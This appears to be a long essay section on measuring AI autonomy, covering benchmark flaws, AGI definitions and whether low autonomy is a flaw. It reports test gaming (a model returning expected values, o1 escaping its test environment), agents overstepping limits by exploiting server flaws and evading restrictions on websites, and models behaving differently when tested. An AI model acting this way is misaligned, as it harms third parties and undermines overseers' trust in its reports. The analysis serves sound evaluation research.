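Researchers might also hold back because a developer could use a good test of agency as a reward in training and end up with a more agentic model. Everitt and colleagues raise this risk about their own measure of goal-directedness, but they still published their code. They think a clear picture of the danger is worth the risk, and they argue that there are "plenty of incentives and opportunities" to train for goal-directedness without their work.

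The reply is convincing for goal-directedness and initiative, because both can make a product more useful. Levy and colleagues have already used need graphs to train a model as well as to test it. The reply is weaker for self-set goals. Few customers want an agent with its own projects, so developers are less likely to be training for them already, and a good test could have more effect. But the lack of demand also gives developers little reason to use the test for training.

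Training on a test can make it a worse measure, even if the training does no harm. A model trained on block towers might learn to measure every block twenty times and still never check the shop's orders. To limit this, testers can keep their tasks private, as ARC Prize does with most of its games. But outsiders then find it harder to use the benchmark or look for faults in it, which can make it less mature by the criteria above.

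Running the test can also be risky. To find out whether an agent would move money without permission, testers have to give it the chance, which comes close to producing the behaviour they fear. They could instead test the underlying abilities separately, as the taxonomy with the selfhood group was meant to allow. Cybersecurity researchers face this difficulty even more directly, but they have still built several benchmarks. In CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues helped to repair, agents attack real vulnerabilities in web applications that the testers run themselves. Testers of autonomy can likewise use a copy of the shop and pretend money, although an agent may be more likely to recognise an artificial shop as a test.

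These worries do not appear to have held the field back much. Concern about dangerous autonomy is a large part of why people measure autonomy at all. METR, for example, stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

### Which causes are specific to autonomy

Tabassi and colleagues count inconsistent behaviour, sensitivity to the setting and the gap between benchmarks and real use as problems characteristic of agents. They say agent testing inherited other problems from the testing of language models, including test questions that leak into training data, training to the test, scores that ignore cost and the expense of evaluation itself. These inherited problems, along with faulty graders and most differences between scaffolds, would also affect a test of booking flights, which doesn't specifically measure autonomy.

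The result of a task isn't enough to score tests of traits. Someone testing a flight-booking agent can compare the final booking with the correct one, but to score goal-directedness, the tester also has to know what the agent could have done. For initiative, the tester has to know what the user wanted, and for self-set goals, where the goal came from. Restraint is also easy to fake, and there is little demand for measurements of traits. These problems are all largely specific to autonomy. Disagreement about definitions is common everywhere but probably causes more problems here.

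The time horizon measures a capability, so most of its problems are common to agent testing in general. That is probably why it is the most mature of the four and should benefit soonest from better shared practice. New benchmarks have begun to adopt that practice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how it meets Zhu and colleagues' checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Better graders and cleaner logs would also improve tests of initiative, but testers would still have to find out what users want from an agent.

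## Whether low autonomy is a flaw in a model not trained for it

Even a well-made test can't show whether a low score is bad. A chat model that never starts work unasked will do poorly on a test of initiative, but its developers may never have wanted it to take initiative. Anyone who sees that score next to 95% for mathematics will probably take it for a weakness.

### The argument

The argument that low autonomy is not a flaw in such a model has three premises and a conclusion:

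1. A flaw is a shortfall from a standard that applies to the thing.
2. The standard for a made thing comes from what its makers intended it to do.
3. The makers of some models did not intend them to act independently.
4. So low autonomy is not a flaw in those models.

A distinction that goes back to Aristotle illustrates the first premise. A blind man and a stone both lack sight, but this is a defect only in the man, because people normally see and stones don't. According to the argument, a model that never acts without being asked is like the stone if its makers only wanted it to answer questions.

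The argument applies to some senses of autonomy more than others. It applies most easily to self-set goals, since hardly anybody builds a model to have projects of its own. It also applies to independence and initiative in models that developers built to wait for requests. It hardly applies to goal-directedness, because nearly every developer wants a model to use its abilities on the task it is given. A model that measures each block once and builds a poor tower falls short of its developers' standard, unless they told it to be quick.

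The first premise is hard to reject, but it doesn't settle which standard applies. Aristotle also considered the mole, which he took to be blind. Blindness would be normal for a mole, even though most animals can see. A chat model can likewise look normal among chat models but deficient among language models in general, many of which developers now train as agents. People who rank both kinds on one leaderboard are making the wider comparison, usually without saying so.

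Low autonomy can matter even when it isn't a flaw. A model that only answers questions may work as its makers intended, but a shop owner who needs something to watch her orders at night can't use it for that, so she would still want to know its autonomy score.

### Use and advertising

The second premise works well for simple tools, since a screwdriver isn't faulty just because it makes a poor chisel. But people use things in ways their makers never planned, and a new use can bring a new standard for judging them.

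Suppose the shop owner takes a model trained only to answer questions, puts it in a scaffold and has it watch the order system. The payment connection fails, and the model does nothing until morning. The fault seems to lie in the system she assembled, because that system was meant to watch orders, and not in the model, which she used for something it wasn't trained to do.

The board's maker loses this defence if it sells the boards for use in roofs. Many AI developers are in a similar position. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, gives examples from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". A company that sells a model as an agent has accepted that the model should be judged as one, whatever the company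 rewarded in training.

An advertisement for a "general assistant" is vaguer. It could mean that the model will help with any request, or that it will do whatever needs doing, asked or not, as a good human assistant would. A buyer who expected the second has a fair complaint, though the company could address it by changing the advertisement instead of the model.

Some standards apply whatever a product's purpose. A toy with poisonous paint is defective however much children enjoy it. Similarly, lacking some of the abilities associated with autonomy can be a flaw whatever a model was trained for. Shapira and colleagues' agents couldn't reliably recognise when a situation was beyond them and hand over to a person. That is a fault in any system that can run commands on a live machine, even if its makers never thought about handovers.

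The second premise is therefore too strong. Makers' intentions set one standard, but use, advertising and the safety of other people can set others. The argument still works for a model that nobody sells or uses as an agent.

### What models learn without anyone intending it

The third premise is about what developers intended, which is harder to establish for a model than for a screwdriver. Developers choose the data and rewards, but training can produce tendencies that nobody wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that models become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem.

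Both models were working on tasks that people had given them, so the examples show models using unwanted methods, not setting their own goals. The piece also cites the growth in METR's time horizons as a sign of initiative, but those measure work on clearly stated tasks. The examples do show that a model can act in ways its makers didn't intend, so a developer's intention to build a tool doesn't establish that the model is one.

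People who follow AI safety have long disagreed about how much agency language models have. One side thinks they have surprisingly little for how intelligent they are. The models respond to a prompt and then stop, with no apparent wish to change the world or escape the computers they run on. Theorists of AI risk hadn't predicted this gap between intelligence and agency, so this side argues that their other predictions deserve less trust.

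The other side replies that language models have a great deal of agency because they learned to imitate text written by people, who are agents. The models write plans that nobody requested, and they can control robots without special training. Within weeks of OpenAI making a new model available in June 2020, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. People on this side also argue that companies will keep adding agency because it makes models more useful.

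The two sides partly mean different things by "autonomy". The first means initiative and self-set goals, which are propensities. The second mostly means the capability to plan and use tools, and people's willingness to give models permission to act. Later evidence is compatible with both views. Time horizons have grown enormously and companies sell agents, but Shapira and colleagues' agents rarely or never started work unasked.

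If the second side is right about human text, no language model is entirely untrained for agency. Even a base model has practice at predicting what people with plans write next. But it can predict a plan without carrying it out, just as it can write a to-do list without doing anything on it. So the third premise is plausible for the propensity to act, but much less plausible for the ability to plan.

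### Whether general intelligence includes autonomy

Some developers say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks. If they describe a model as AGI, it might have to meet the standard for AGI regardless of what they designed it to do, so it matters whether that standard includes autonomy.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) discuss this definition and eight others, and propose one that leaves autonomy out. They rate systems by performance (how well a system does compared with skilled adults) and generality (the range of tasks it can do). "Competent AGI", for example, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult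 on most cognitive tasks.

In "Levels of AGI", a system qualifies as AGI by showing that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. Greater ability makes more independent uses possible, but people still choose among them. "Levels of AGI" compares this with self-driving cars. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may want to drive manually to teach a learner, to take a licence test, for fun, or because the sensors have failed. A developer could likewise build AGI and decide not to let it act by itself.

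Morris and colleagues require a general system to have some abilities that matter for autonomy. It must be able to learn new skills and to ask a person for help when it needs to. Asking for help makes a model less independent, so a model could become more general by their definition while scoring lower when autonomy is measured only by counting human interventions.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and adapts psychological tests designed for people to measure this. The tests cover ten equally weighted areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

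Autonomy is not one of the ten areas in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Planning is worth one percentage point, and the sample problem is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights and a friend's schedule. A model that couldn't plan at all could therefore score 99%, just short of AGI. Initiative plays only a small part, in a memory test of whether a model keeps applying a user's preferences without a reminder. The paper gives separate names to the kinds of AI that would need a lot of autonomy. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development without people. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

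In these test-based definitions of AGI, a tester poses every problem, so the natural reading is that answering when prompted is enough, though the definitions include no explicit statement of this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out this gap. It finds that the structure of the tests excludes autonomous agency, but that stating this explicitly would remove an ambiguity that could affect decisions.

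*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) proposes three levels, and only the highest requires a system that can keep improving itself without human intervention. Even then, someone else gives the system its goal, which may be vague. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for autonomy and other properties. Its lowest level, fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while the next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on limited tasks. A high autonomy score is therefore little evidence of intelligence unless one also knows how hard the work was.

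| Definition | Place of autonomy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Part of the definition |
| Morris and colleagues | Separate scale, chosen at deployment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out, apart from small tests of planning and remembered preferences |
| *How Far Are We From AGI* | Required only at the top level |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Numerical threshold alongside other properties |

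It seems better to keep independence out of the definition of intelligence. Otherwise, a model would count as less intelligent whenever its owner withdrew a permission. The case for including initiative is stronger, because people count noticing what needs doing as part of intelligence. But testers can check that ability by showing a model server logs and asking what needs attention. If it points out an expiring certificate, it can notice such problems, whether or not it would have mentioned this one unasked. The question is a hint, so the test is easier than real life, but it measures the ability that claims of general intelligence are usually about.

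Low autonomy is therefore a flaw in a model claimed to have general intelligence only if the developer's definition of the term requires autonomy. OpenAI's definition does, so a developer that uses it has accepted a requirement that most other definitions don't include.

### Four causes of a low score

Whether a low score is a flaw also depends on its cause. The model may lack the capability to do the work. It may have the capability but little propensity to use it unprompted, either because it wasn't trained to or because its developer trained it to hold back. Or it may not have permission to act from the people and software around it.

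The word "autonomy" can mean either a capability or a permission. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reports that people generally define it either as the absence of human oversight or as the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. Its own definition refers to long sequences of actions "without necessary human supervision or correction". The word "necessary" makes this a capability, so an agent that could work alone counts as autonomous even if somebody is watching it. The same agent would not count as autonomous if the term meant the absence of human oversight.

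Testers can change one thing at a time to tell the causes apart. In the invented example below, four agents each act on only 2 of 20 unstated needs in a copy of the shop. The testers first give each agent full access, then also tell it to look for problems nobody has mentioned and fix them. Next, they give it brief further training on examples from other businesses and repeat the test with the same access and instructions. Finally, they test an earlier version of the model, from before its developer trained it to hold back, with full access but no special instructions.

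| Cause | As found | Full access | Also told to look | Also trained briefly | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 2 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Trained to hold back | 2 | 2 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| No training for it | 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Unable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first agent only needed access. The second needed to be told it was allowed to act, though its earlier version acted without being told. The third improved a little when told what to do and a lot after a few examples, while nothing helped the fourth much.

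Real results are rarely this clear. A developer may have trained a model to hold back even when a user tells it to go ahead, for example when moving money. The second agent would then look like the third until testers tried a version from before that training. Outsiders often can't do this, because developers of closed models seldom release earlier versions.

Some of the studies described earlier effectively carried out parts of this procedure. Wu and colleagues' agents could act on users' hidden preferences once they were told them, but they seldom asked the right questions, even when they were required to ask some. The agents seem to have lacked skill in asking.

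Further training helped De Min and colleagues' models, which learned to ask for a better picture, and Levy and colleagues' small questioner, so a lack of training was evidently a large part of the problem. But training can either bring out an ability that a model already has or create a new one. If a few examples of one kind of need improve an agent's work on quite different kinds, the agent probably had the ability already. It has probably learned something new if the training takes thousands of examples and the gain is limited to that kind of need. De Min and colleagues' models improved on kinds of pictures they hadn't trained on, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they already had the ability.

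Poor elicitation can make any of the causes of low autonomy look like inability. For example, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, "Expert" for the pictures it could produce, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because most people found it too hard to write good prompts.

An instruction can also change what the test measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent had to respond to a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models whose output most often misstated the test's purpose.

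Telling an agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it a wrong one moved the rate substantially in opposite directions. A low score can therefore come partly from a bad guess about what the testers want. An agent that mistakes a test of initiative for a test of caution might not renew a certificate that it would have renewed in an ordinary shop. Hsu and Arnesen studied responses to obstacles, not initiative, so the size of any such effect on initiative is unknown. Testers who explain the purpose of a test should report that score separately from the unprompted one, because the explanation removes part of what they wanted to measure.

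The argument about flaws is easier to apply once testers know the cause of a model's low autonomy. If the cause is a lack of permission, the model isn't flawed, and people may be giving agents less independence than they could handle. Deliberate restraint is a success by the developer's standard, though it can go too far. The argument was made for models that weren't trained for autonomy. A model's inability to do the work is a flaw if its makers or sellers present the model as able to do it.

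### The case for keeping autonomy low

Some researchers think developers should aim for low autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a system can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face see this loss of control as a reason to stop well short of full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they examine what happens to 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, as users hand over more control.

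Several risks grow with autonomy. An agent that acts on a wrong answer can carry the error through many further steps, while a model that only gives the answer misleads one reader. An agent that can make purchases from its owner's bank account can also empty the account. Actions that look safe one at a time may be harmful in combination, and people who trust the agent too much are less likely to catch these problems.

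Mitchell and colleagues also give a Cold War example. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The system's low autonomy was a virtue, because a false alarm that goes to a person is far less dangerous than one that launches missiles.

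They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. The claim of no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which efficiency, relevance and help for users can all improve as autonomy rises. They may think semi-autonomous systems can provide most of these benefits, which is probably true during office hours, when a person can answer questions. It is less obviously true of the shop at two in the morning, when the order system would stay broken until eight without an independent agent.

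Their definition of full autonomy is also very broad. They describe it as writing and executing code beyond predefined constraints, but their table of levels requires only that a system create and execute new code. By that standard, most coding agents are fully autonomous, even one that works in an isolated copy of a project while a programmer reviews everything it produces. The case against full autonomy is much more convincing for agents whose limits nobody can enforce.

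Mitchell and colleagues argue that if anyone develops AGI, people should keep some control over it. They are responding to people who want full autonomy because it might help us understand human intelligence or offset human errors, and to the view that AGI would have to be fully autonomous. Their position is at least coherent under Morris and colleagues' definition, which allows for an AGI that its developers never let act alone.

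A more radical proposal is to build advanced AI that isn't an agent. Such a system might explain and predict things while people decide what to do, or it might consist of many narrow services that each do one limited job. Since it would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world, it would have less reason to seek power or resist correction, so its designers would intend it to score zero for initiative.

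Critics reply that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. If a model can answer "What should I do next?" well enough, a short script that carries out each answer and asks again makes it an agent. A company that refuses to do this may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a serious objection to relying on non-agentic AI for safety, but it concerns what people will do with a model and doesn't show that a model is worse for lacking autonomy. If anything, it is another reason to measure a model's capability separately from its propensity to act, because adding a script can quickly change how much the model does without being asked.

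### When an agent should have stopped

An agent can also fail by continuing when it should stop. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on real websites and servers. In some, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade its web tool's limits. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

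Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the term means that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

Persistence of this kind could raise an agent's scores. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent obtained the data would record a success, and the agent might get full marks on a measure of goal-directedness for using every ability it had. The retrained model might stop at the fee and score lower, so anyone who saw only the two scores would think the model had got worse.

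Low autonomy is a flaw only if somebody had reason to expect more of the model. That condition doesn't apply when a model gets past restrictions on other people's websites. This is a flaw whatever the model's makers intended, because the websites' owners never agreed to the makers' purposes.

A model can still be too restrained. An agent that gives up at the first error message is useless for a long repair, and the shop owner wants it to retry a failed connection. Developers have to train a model to distinguish an obstacle, such as a crashed program, from a restriction, such as a locked account. A test could include both and score them separately, as the balanced score for initiative does with needs and quiet nights.

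### Four systems and how to report their scores

The base model is most like the stone, because its developer hasn't yet prepared it for any job. If it writes imaginary log entries while the queue stalls, whoever put it in charge of the queue is at fault. Its low score is still a useful baseline, because comparing it with the finished model's score shows what post-training added or removed.

Low autonomy is only sometimes a flaw in a chat assistant. If the product replies only when a user writes, the assistant does nothing between conversations because it isn't permitted to. Within a conversation, though, its makers usually promise that it will be helpful, so it can fairly count as a weakness if the model wishes the user a safe drive without mentioning the order in which to pack the car. Frequent questions are harder to judge because the model may have been trained to clarify ambiguous requests.

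The defence that a model wasn't trained for autonomy is weakest for a coding agent, because its developer makes and sells it to carry out tasks. The agent is flawed if it can't finish repairs as long as those its developer advertises. Stopping before every command isn't a flaw if the agent stops only because the software requires approval. A tester can check whether this is the cause by turning off the requirement in a safe copy.

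The order-system agent shows why one system may need several verdicts. It issued no refunds because the owner had locked the payment account, so this is not evidence of a flaw in the model. Its lack of any project of its own is not a flaw either. Skipping the final check of the orders is a flaw, because the owner asked it to keep orders flowing and it could have done the check.

A benchmark could make these differences clear in a sentence next to each score. The figures here are invented.

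| System | A fair report of a low score |
|---|---|
| Base model | "Acted on 0 of 20 unstated needs; its developer has not trained it to carry out tasks, so treat this as a baseline." |
| Chat assistant | "Offered useful unrequested help at 15% of openings in conversation; the product does not let it act between conversations." |
| Coding agent | "Finished no four-hour repairs without a person under default settings, which require approval, and 45% with approval switched off." |
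| Order-system agent | "Issued 0 of 11 refunds without access to the payment account, and all 11 in a copy with access and an explicit order." |

The first sentence relies on the developer's account of how it trained the model, which outsiders may not be able to check. Publishing the last two requires paying for a second run under changed conditions. A tester who can't afford that run can still write that the cause of the low score is unknown.
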